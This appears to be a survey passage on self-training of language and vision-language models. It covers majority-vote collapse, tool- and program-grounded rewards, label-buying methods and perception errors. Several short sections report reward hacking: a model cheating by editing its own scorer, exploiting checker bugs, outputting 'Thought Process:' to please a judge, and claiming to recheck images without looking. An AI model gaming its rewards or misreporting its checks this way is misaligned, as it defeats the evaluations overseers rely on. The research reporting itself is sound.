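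These results describe models from 2023. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train models to reason at length, and such models notice and fix some of their own errors before they answer. *Sherlock* also gained a little from revising its answers. It is therefore too strong to say that current models cannot correct themselves. But these models learned to do so with outside help, from answer keys or, in *Sherlock*'s case, annotated examples, so their success does not show that a model can acquire the skill from its own signals alone.

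### How a vote increases its own lead

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states the sharpening argument mathematically. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that no person supplies the answers. The team is different from the one behind VisPlay. Zuo was also the first author of the TTRL paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who developed the voting method.

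Suppose that each update maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities differ from the current ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best new policy is

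$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the update multiplies the probability of each response that gives the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone and rescales everything. If the winning answer has a total probability of $p_k$, its new probability is

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

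Each update multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1 over three updates. Its probability rises to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the phone-case agent buys the transparent case with a probability of 0.75, three updates raise that to 0.96 and lower the probability of buying the right case from 0.25 to 0.04.

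He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability approaches 1 under two assumptions:

- the same answer wins the vote in every round, which is likely if the sample is large;
- every update raises that answer's probability by more than a negligible amount.

If each update also reaches the optimum, the remaining distance from 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, which is one half in the example. The final policy is the starting model restricted to responses that give the original winning answer, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

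The researchers checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, training on each separately with 1,024 answers per vote. The winning answers started with 7 to 15% of the vote and had 98.5 to 99.8% by step 50. The researchers sketch a similar argument for most certainty rewards, in which a more probable response earns a higher reward and the update makes it even more probable.

The proof depends on penalizing distance from the current policy, which changes with every update. A penalty for distance from the starting model would hold the answer's probability in the example at 0.67, because the reward could only double its original odds. In practice, such penalties are usually too weak to have this effect. The researchers tested one with $\beta = 0.005$, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

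Sharpening alone would also make accuracy level off rather than collapse. If the model converges on its first majority answer to every question, accuracy levels off at the share of questions where that answer was right. That share is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers, so the theorem explains the early gains better than it explains what happens later.

### Rise and fall in training

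In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small text model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the internal reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which researchers call collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, where each step is one round of sampling and updating.

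He et al. compared five internal rewards, which failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short responses, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token response about 0.00003. The other two rewards average over tokens, one using the entropy of each prediction and the other the log-probability of each chosen token. Both produced repetitive text, because a model can predict a repeated phrase almost perfectly, so each repetition improves the average.

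To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch of answers, the drift penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every combination eventually led to a decline. With majority voting, sampling more answers hastened the collapse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight. The drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

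Self-certainty was a partial exception, because it stayed stable in several of these tests but brought little improvement. But when Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, the self-certainty method, accuracy on a validation set fell from 73.43% to zero between steps 30 and 80, while self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54. In one solution, the model worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 out of its list of divisors and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher than at its most accurate checkpoint, so the checking had raised its confidence without exposing the error.

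He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, its preference changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome depended largely on whether the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct.

Some models lasted much longer than others, and the researchers measured this with the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, almost all of the model's answers agree with the vote and are wrong. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. The measurement used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on all seven.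 He and colleagues say that the measurement requires no correct answers, but computing reward accuracy as they define it requires an answer key.

### Training that did not collapse

The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suspect that a small set lets the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After training on 32 problems, the model's probabilities had moved about half as far from the starting model's as they had after training on 512.

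This favours test-time methods such as TTRL, which train on the test questions themselves. On 40 competition problems, internal reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on a separate set of problems. TTRL's strong results are therefore consistent with the collapse on 17,000 problems.

Training on wrong votes sometimes improved accuracy. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of a 64-answer vote. After 100 steps of training, every vote on these problems was wrong, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. The model had learned almost no correct answers from the votes, so the improvement must have come from something else. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from internal rewards to learning the right output format. Sharpening might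 also spread to other questions on which the model's most common answer is right. In either case, an early gain is weak evidence that the votes were correct.

Such spillover may explain why a model trained with TTRL can outperform its initial vote, a result that does not fit the theorem. Even a 1,024-answer vote by the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.79% of the time, while the trained model's single answers averaged 68.10%. If each question had settled on its first majority answer, accuracy would have stopped near 50.79%. The winning answer must therefore have changed on some questions, mostly for the better. The claim that internal loops *only* sharpen existing beliefs is too strong if applied to each question separately.

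Self-judgment was another exception on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from its own verdicts, the instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts. In the researchers' main comparison, the base models' verdicts became less accurate around step 200 but later recovered, and true performance kept rising. He and colleagues class this reward as external because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the model gave the verdicts itself, so the result also supports the view that internal signals can be enough when checking is easy.

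### How questions affect one another

The theorem treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why training is safe with 128 problems but fails with 512. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes this difference to the weights that all questions share. Some changes to the weights push every answer in the same direction, for example towards a particular number or a shorter response. Every question trains the shared part of the model, whereas the part specific to one question is trained only when that question comes up.

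Ding studies this with a simplified model of $N$ yes-or-no questions. The log-odds of answering yes to question $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that question, $v$ is shared by all of them and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sharing. On average, training changes the log-odds at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. For votes among three answers, $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of yes.

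The first term makes the most likely answer to each question more likely, and it gets weaker as $N$ grows. The second term pushes the answers to all questions in the same direction, and its strength does not depend on $N$. If half the questions lean towards yes and half towards no, their contributions to this shared push cancel. Random sampling soon upsets this balance. If it shifts towards yes, the shared push raises the model's confidence on the yes questions and lowers it on the no questions, which moves the average further towards yes.

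This feedback operates only while the questions are undecided. Once a question gives its favourite answer more than about 79% of the time, an extra push has less and less effect. With more questions, each takes longer to reach that point, which leaves more time for the shared push to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]},$$

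where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the initial log-odds of each question's favourite answer and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$.

For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and each question starts with a 62% chance of its favourite answer, so $a = 0.5$ and $F(a)$ is about 0.058. Ding's simulations give about 2.6 for the numerator, so the critical number is a little over 500. In simulations with these settings, it was 536. When training collapsed, the internal reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question received the same answer. Ding reports that Shafayat and colleagues saw language models reach the same extreme in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

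Confident models did not collapse in the simulations. When every question started above the 79% threshold, no answers changed, even with many more questions and much longer training. High confidence did not fully protect a real neural network. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. One version started so confident that the theory predicted almost no risk of collapse, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

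When Ding redesigned the Transformer's output so that a push common to all inputs would cancel out, the Transformer never collapsed. Adding the push back made it collapse. This is good evidence that the shared push causes collapse in a small network, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model, where many different shared changes could happen at once.

### Delaying the collapse

Supporters of internal signals reply that better methods can keep training stable. In one comparison, the accuracy of Lu and colleagues' selective certainty method fell 0.7 points from its peak of 73.4%, while Intuitor's fell 7.0 points. Simpler changes to Intuitor did not keep training stable. Rewarding only the two most certain responses to each question raised peak accuracy to 75.89%, but accuracy then fell to 6.14% by the end of training. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses left final accuracy at 15.14%.

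The selective method still cannot identify which of the model's confident answers are wrong. At the end of one run, 73.27% of the responses its filter kept were correct, only slightly more than the 71.09% of all responses. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that stabilisers without an outside signal can delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. Discarding questions with close votes would not solve this, because a consistent mistake produces a clear majority.

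In Ding's experiments, a stabiliser that rewarded a balance of yes and no answers stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer every time. Its accuracy still fell to chance, because it settled on an arbitrary rule that produced equal numbers of each answer. Training on other questions may sometimes overturn a wrong consensus, as the evidence of spillover suggests, but with an internal reward there is no reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

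All of these experiments on collapse and stabilisers used text, mostly mathematics problems, or strings of digits, and none involved images or operating a screen. The sharpening equation would apply equally to a multimodal agent, because it contains only rewards and probabilities, but the speed and form of any collapse could differ. A visual weakness could even worsen the collapse. If an agent often mistakes transparent material for opaque, it may make the same error on many shopping requests, and each wrong majority would reinforce the others.

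## The case for grounding reflection in tools, programs and outcomes

Researchers who favour external grounding accept that a model's own reflection can help diagnose a failure and suggest a repair. They argue that some step in the loop must also bring in evidence that the model's beliefs cannot change, such as the material listed in the shop's database.

Grounding reflection in outside evidence would make the reward depend on the right answer, a dependence that internal rewards lack. A grounded reward has the form $r(y, e)$, where $y$ is the model's answer and $e$ is an observation from outside the model, such as a program's output. If the right answer were different, $e$ could differ too, and so could the update. Different systems use this evidence to inform a critique, supply a label, choose which tasks the agent practises on, or correct a small share of the votes.

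### Agent0-VL: tool calls during the critique

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0-VL*, describe a vision-language agent that uses tools to check its work as well as to do it. One model plays two roles, a Solver and a Verifier, and the prompt tells it which role to take. It handles a question about an image as follows:

1. The Solver reasons in steps and calls tools when it needs them, for example to run Python code or to crop and enlarge part of the image. It reads each result before continuing.
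2. The Verifier reviews every step along with the tool's output, and can call tools again to check a fact.
3. For each step, the Verifier returns a score from −1 to 1 for correctness, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a critique of at most two sentences.
4. If the confidence is below 0.7, the model proposes a small correction to that step and the Solver redoes it.
5. The system adds up the rewards for the attempt and updates the model with GRPO.

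The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_{\text{proc}}^{(t)} = \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r(\text{tool}_t) + \text{score}_t \cdot \text{conf}_t - \beta_{\text{div}} D_t.$$

The first term rewards correctness according to the tools. The second is the Verifier's score multiplied by its confidence, so a score of 0.8 contributes 0.72 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.2. In the last term, $D_t$ is a divergence penalty that keeps the model's two roles aligned. The constants $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ and $\beta_{\text{div}}$ set the weights.

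A gate controls repairs:

$$g_t = \sigma\big(\kappa(0.7 - \text{conf}_t)\big), \qquad r_t = r_{\text{proc}}^{(t)} - g_t\, C_{\text{repair}}.$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises, and $C_{\text{repair}}$ is a small penalty that discourages needless repairs. The gate depends on the Verifier's confidence, not its score. As written, the rule therefore sends back for repair only the steps on which the Verifier's confidence is low. It skips any step that the Verifier confidently rejects, as well as any wrong step that it confidently approves.

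The return for a whole attempt is $\alpha_{\text{out}} r_{\text{out}} + \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, which combines a reward for the final outcome with the step rewards, where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The Solver and the Verifier share the same weights, so each update changes both. The model could therefore raise its return by inflating its own scores, which the tool results are meant to prevent.

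The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 58.3 to 65.6. The paper's headline figure of 12.5% is the relative increase, and the absolute gain is 7.3 points. A version of the same model trained only to use tools scored 59.5. The method also raised the average of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.3 to 74.6. The trained Verifier improved other models' results when it scored their answers, raising Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average over six benchmarks from 64.4 to 69.1.

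Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and retrained it:

| Version | Mathematics average | HallusionBench | ChartQA | MMMU (college-level questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Agent0-VL-7B | 59.4 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 61.1 |
| No repairs | 57.5 | 71.6 | 86.1 | 57.9 |
| No tools | 53.1 | 67.5 | 86.2 | 54.7 |
| Supervised training only | 51.8 | 65.8 | 85.4 | 52.5 |
| Base model | 50.3 | 65.0 | 83.5 | 50.6 |

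Removing the tools lowered the mathematics score by 6.3 points, more than three times the drop from removing repairs. But the "no tools" version takes tools away from both roles, so some of the drop must come from a Solver that can no longer calculate. The experiment therefore does not isolate the value of checking with tools. The MMMU gain is also uncertain, because the base model scores 58.6 on that benchmark in the paper's main comparison instead of 50.6.

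### The outside help behind "zero external reward"

Liu and colleagues call their method "zero-external-reward evolution". The lay summary of *Agent0-VL* for the machine-learning conference ICML describes continuous improvement "without any human grading". The training procedure in the paper's appendices includes a good deal of outside help:

- **Teacher data.** GPT-5 and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the reasoning traces for about 200,000 training examples, some of which demonstrate verification and repair.
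- **Filtering.** A sandbox ran the tool calls, another model checked that the reasoning, tool outputs and answers were consistent, and people reviewed about 10,000 samples.
- **Known answers.** Before self-evolution began, the model spent two epochs, or passes through the data, in ordinary reinforcement learning with "externally defined correctness signals". The self-evolving phase lasted one epoch.
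- **Benchmark questions.** The roughly 40,000 examples for reinforcement learning draw on MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath and ChartQA, all of which also appear in the evaluation. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they kept training and test questions apart.
- **Tool outputs.** Code and image tools return evidence from outside the model throughout.

The label therefore fits only the rewards in the final phase, and even those depend partly on tools. The ablation does not show how much that phase contributed, because the version with only supervised training also appears to lack the two epochs with known answers. Agent0-VL is good evidence that larger models and answer keys can teach a model to criticise its own work with tools, but weak evidence that a model can start such a loop without that help.

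### Votes, judges and programs on the same questions

Training a model on its own majority answers can make it less accurate on visual tasks. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained this way on questions about 250 bar, line and scatter charts. Its accuracy on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which were new to it, fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. On the familiar chart types, accuracy fell in three runs and rose by at most one point in the other two.

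*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a calculation. In its system, VQS, the model describes an image as a structured record, and a fixed program writes a training question from the record and computes the answer. The record lists objects, their attributes and their relations for a photograph, data points for a chart, and labelled parts and arrows for a diagram. In one infographic, the model read 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States. A program then generated a question about how much higher China's figure was and stored the answer, 994.

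Each question must pass three filters. First, the same model checks every fact that the program used against the image, one short claim at a time, and must confirm them all. The model then tries to answer four times without the image, and the system drops the question if more than half of the answers are right. Finally, the model answers eight times with the image, and the system keeps the question only if some answers are right and some are wrong. GRPO trains the model on the questions that remain.

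Human raters compared three sources of labels on the same 500 questions. One source was a vote over five answers per question, and another was a model judge that picked from the same five.

| Source of the label | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Right labels (approx.) | Wrong labels (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
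| Programs and fact-checks | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. Programs produced about as many right labels as the vote did, but only a fifth as many wrong ones. Part of this advantage may come from the programs discarding more questions, since a vote that kept only its clearest majorities would probably be more accurate too. The questions came from VQS's own templates, so the audit covers only tasks whose answers a program can compute.

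Models trained on better labels also improved more. VQS raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average score on ten benchmarks by 3.2 points, from 59.2 to 62.4. VisPlay, which uses votes, raised it by 0.3 points, and the best competing method raised it by 1.0. VQS also raised the 4B model's average by 2.3 points and the 8B model's by 2.4. Without the fact-checks, the 2B model reached only 60.9.

Calling VQS a "program" overstates its independence from the model, because the model writes the records and a copy with the same weights checks them and may miss the same errors. To test for this, Heakl and colleagues altered 247 claims to make them false, and the checker rejected 244. They also had four other models grade the original claims. Among the claims that VQS's checker accepted, the share rejected by at least two of the other models was zero for claims about whether an object was present, 8.3% for chart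 values and 26.7% for arrows in diagrams. The other models may also be wrong, but the checker seems most likely to share the model's mistakes on claims about fine visual detail.

The quality of the records matters a great deal. VQS trains the record-writing model on whichever of its own records have the highest share of confirmed claims. Without this step, 13.2% of the computed answers in a hand-checked sample were wrong, and the average score fell to 58.0, below the untrained model's. That error rate is well below the vote's 24%, but each error from a program may do more harm than one from a vote, perhaps because one misread record can produce several wrong questions.

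### The model diagnoses, and a program verifies

Why does VQS work at all if the model supplies the facts? Heakl and colleagues suggest that a short claim is easier to judge than a whole answer. Another approach avoids the problem by starting from the program, so that the facts are known before the image exists. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, do this with charts. Their model, based on BAGEL-7B, can both read and generate images. Each round of their method, RSI, has four stages:

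1. The model draws charts directly from 336 written requests.
2. It reads its drawings and reports which requirements they fail to meet, such as a bar with the wrong height.
3. Fixed rules turn these failures into a plan for new practice examples. The model writes plotting programs for them, and a sandbox runs the programs and records what they draw.
4. The system keeps a chart only if that record matches the specification. The verified charts train the model's drawing, while deliberately altered copies train its reading.

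The model thus uses reflection to choose what to practise and execution to determine what counts as correct. To test the role of execution, the researchers gave two versions of the model the same 15,320 requests and the same number of training steps. One version drew two images per request and trained on the one its own reader preferred. The other trained on verified charts. On requests with familiar words but new phrasing, training on the preferred images added 0.5 points, while training on verified charts added 8.6. On a harder set with rarer words and new number formats, the gains were 1.2 and 4.2 points, respectively.

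This comparison changes the source of the drawings as well as the judge. Given two bad drawings, even a perfect judge can only pick a bad one, whereas a plotting program produces an exact drawing. Execution's advantage therefore comes partly from supplying correct examples, so the result is weaker evidence of how accurately each method detects errors.

After four rounds, the score on the easier set rose from 45.7% to 60.2%. Training further on the original data gave 46.3%, and training on verified charts spread evenly over all skills gave 56.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from verified examples, and choosing them by reflection added 3.5 points. These scores came from the starting model's own reader, but the improvement was also large when scored with an unrelated model, from 37.4% to 57.9%.

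The reflection was useful even though it missed many errors. In a human audit of 392 questions about the model's own drawings, the reader accepted about a third of the requirements that the drawings did not meet, and this rate was no better after three rounds of training. But its ranking of which kinds of requirement failed most often correlated with the human auditors' ranking at 0.82 or higher (1 is perfect agreement). A verifier that approves a third of flaws would be a poor source of rewards, but it can still choose useful practice material if something else guarantees that the material is correct.

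Verified examples did not stop the model from forgetting. The third round replaced the old vocabulary with new topics, and the share of old-vocabulary category labels that the model drew exactly right fell from 72% to 60%. The model relearned the old words when later rounds included earlier words in half of the examples. Over the four rounds, the reader also lost 2.6 points on MMBench and 3.0 on MMMU, both broad tests of image understanding. Only 5% of its training data was general visual material. Execution can verify each chart, but someone still has to choose a mix of examples that preserves what the model already knows.

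### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

If execution takes a lot of compute, it helps to know where in a loop it matters most. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of execution that most systems combine. Execution can filter which self-written tasks enter training, and it can determine which answers the reward treats as right.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a text model, on a game in which it acts as a proposer, writing a Python function and an input, and as a solver, predicting what the function will print. A strict filter runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. Without the filter, any task in a readable format is admitted. The solver is rewarded either for matching the executed output or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer is rewarded more when the solver fails,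 as measured against either the executed output or the proposer's own stated answer. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language of 15 operators in which every valid expression has exactly one integer value.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Toy language, filter on | Toy language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Execution | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
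| Execution | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Own answer | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Own answer | Execution | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language. With the filter on, the solver learned almost as much from agreement as from executed answers. Without it, every Python run collapsed, even those with execution rewards. The pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because they printed a set in an unpredictable order, and the solver learns nothing from being rewarded for matching one such output. The toy language has no ambiguous expressions, and the execution reward kept accuracy near its starting level there without a filter, while agreement still led to collapse.

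Pu and colleagues also found that grounding only part of the loop can do harm. Without the filter, a solver that learned from agreement collapsed faster when execution guided the proposer. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, so the solver's answers converge sooner, whether right or wrong.

Training is sensitive to errors in the filter. When the filter let in 5% of the programs that failed the check, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate but only 0.004 at 40%. Starting with a perfect filter did not protect a run from later leaks. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 steps had an accuracy of 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the perfect filter.

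Pu and colleagues conclude from these results that a strict filter is enough for stability under any reward they tried, but this probably does not hold generally. The 17,000 mathematics problems on which He, Zuo and colleagues saw majority voting collapse were written for competitions and had definite answers, so they would pass such a filter. A filter ensures that a question has a right answer, but not that the model's most common answer is right. It also does not ensure a steady supply of new tasks. Late in the strict run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and learning stalled.

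### Buying a few correct answers

Another way to save effort is to keep the votes and correct only some of them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 text models on mathematics problems with correct answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after masking every wrong one. The run with all the votes improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the masked run stayed stable. Masking needs an answer key, so this is a diagnostic experiment and not a usable method, but it shows that removing wrong labels can be enough to prevent the collapse, without replacing them with correct ones.

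Wrong votes do unequal damage, and the researchers measure it with the corrective advantage gap,

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2,$$

where $A$ lists the advantages that GRPO would compute from the correct answer and $\tilde{A}$ lists those it computes from the vote. A correct vote has a gap of zero. In the phone-case example, where the vote favours the six wrong purchases out of eight, every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap is about 5.7, the largest possible for eight attempts. In the earlier example of scattered answers, where two wrong 7s outvote a single correct 12, the gap is about 4.4. With one label to spend, the phone case is the better purchase.

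Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so the method, CARE, has to predict it. One small classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE accepts the votes rated most reliable. For the rest, a second classifier estimates the gap, and CARE buys correct answers where the estimated gap is largest and discards the remaining questions. The purchased answers also become training data for the classifiers.

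CARE bought labels for 20% of the questions, or roughly 3,400 for each of two passes through about 17,000 problems. Average scores over six sets of mathematics problems were:

| Model | Votes only | 20% labels, chosen at random | 20% labels, chosen by CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

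Supplying correct answers to thousands of randomly chosen questions barely helped, because the other 80% of questions still used votes, and the wrong votes still led to collapse. Training on those correct answers alone worked better than combining them with the votes. On the 1.7B model, CARE matched training on all labels once it had 40% of them. A small amount of grounding can therefore help a lot, provided the system also stops learning from unreliable votes.

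*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the updates that five models would receive from votes and from correct answers. When the errors on different questions are unrelated, they largely cancel over a large batch, and the two updates point in the same direction. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random did not change that direction, but flipping the same share according to one shared rule destroyed it. These findings partly support voting, although training on correct answers still gave better results in the end. They also suggest that grounding is most urgent for errors that many tasks share, such as a failure to recognise transparent plastic, because these do not cancel.

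### Proofs and programs as a check on the vote

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the majority answer without an answer key. *JURY-RL* (2026) has a model try to prove that answer in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and counts the answer only if the proof succeeds. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser check, giving votes more weight when the results of running code support them. It reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so votes most need checking on the questions where a model has most to learn.

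*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) measures how much proofs help a model choose among its own answers, without any training. For each of 630 problems, the system accepts an answer it can prove and otherwise falls back on a vote over eight responses. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rose from 52.9% with the vote alone to as much as 59.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, whose votes were already right 94.1% of the time, gained 0.2 to 0.6 points, because most of the answers the system could prove were ones its responses already agreed on.

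Between 0.7% and 1.2% of the proven answers were wrong. The proofs were valid, but the formal statements did not match the original questions. This problem can be worse in other systems. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct.

### The costs of grounding

Programs can check only what someone has found a way to specify. VQS depends on 70 families of hand-written templates, and its gain on the 2B model was 1.9 points with ten families and 3.2 with all 70. RSI covers seven types of chart, and its gains hardly carried over to a harder chart benchmark, where the score rose from 11.0% to 11.9%. No template computes whether an edit made a photo look warmer. Jiang places image generation among the settings where good feedback is scarce. Agents that operate websites can get better feedback,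 but each attempt takes a lot of resources, and robots outside a simulator face both problems.

Checkers also make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting. Software tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

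Random mistakes by a checker mostly slow learning down, but mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous because training rewards the trigger. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Another model was trained against a fixed language-model judge that favored phrases resembling the start of careful reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

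A model may be able to tamper with or exploit evidence that comes from outside it. When a small model could edit the program that scored it, it learned to cheat 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the tasks. The shopping agent cannot edit the shop's database, but the database may contain errors. If a few transparent cases are labelled "opaque" there, a script that reads the label will reward the agent for buying them, and the agent may learn to look for those listings.

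## Can a model find its own mistakes about an image?

When no database or program can settle a question, an agent has to check its answer against the image. It can consult the image itself or the description it has already written. If it relies on the description when reflecting, it cannot discover that the description is wrong.

### A misread bar

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 340 in 2021 and 430 in 2022, and a user asks how much sales rose. The model misreads the second bar as 480 and answers 140 instead of 90. When told to check its work, it subtracts the same two numbers again and gets 140. It can repeat this check and keep getting the same result, because the check covers only the subtraction, which was correct.

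The misread bar is an error of perception, which means the model described the image incorrectly. If the model had read both bars correctly but subtracted wrong, it would have made an error of reasoning, which it could have found by rereading the text.

If a model reflects on its written text $w$ without using the image $x$, it approves the answer with probability $P(\text{approve} \mid w)$, whatever $x$ contains. It therefore approves "480 − 340 = 140" equally often whether the bar in the chart is at 480, which would make the text correct, or at 430, which would make it wrong. For such answers, the generation-verification gap is zero.

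Some perception errors are detectable from the text alone. If a model reads the slices of a pie chart as 40%, 37% and 35%, the total of 112% shows that there is a mistake, but not which slice the model misread.

Perception errors are common in models that reason at length. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) sorted the failures of Vision-R1, a vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and found that most were perception errors. As such a model reasons longer, it has more text to rely on and can more easily stop attending to the image.

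### Saying "let me check" without looking

Reasoning models often write that they will look at the figure again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests whether they do by swapping the image partway through the reasoning. A model that looks again should notice that the image no longer matches its earlier reasoning, and then do about as well as if it had seen the new image from the start. The models paid too little attention to the image during reflection to correct their reasoning. Longer reasoning made them more likely to say they would check the image without doing so.

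*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) examines which part of the earlier text makes a model keep an outdated answer. It removed and reordered pieces of 16 models' reasoning after the visual evidence had changed. Earlier statements of what the image contained had the strongest influence, such as the line giving sales of 480 for 2022 in the chart example.

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ask whether apparent self-correction improves answers. They tested five vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning, with two to seven billion parameters, on 754 geometry problems and 1,000 questions from MathVista, a broader test of visual mathematics. Another model flagged each response that contained an "aha moment", where the tested model backtracked or checked its own steps.

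The first measure is the probability that a selected answer is correct given that it contains an aha moment. The best results across several selection methods ranged from 28.1% for the weakest model to 65.5% for the strongest, close to the models' overall accuracy on the geometry problems. The second measure is how often, when the selected answer was wrong, one of the rejected answers was correct and contained an aha moment. This happened in 2.7% to 19.5% of cases.

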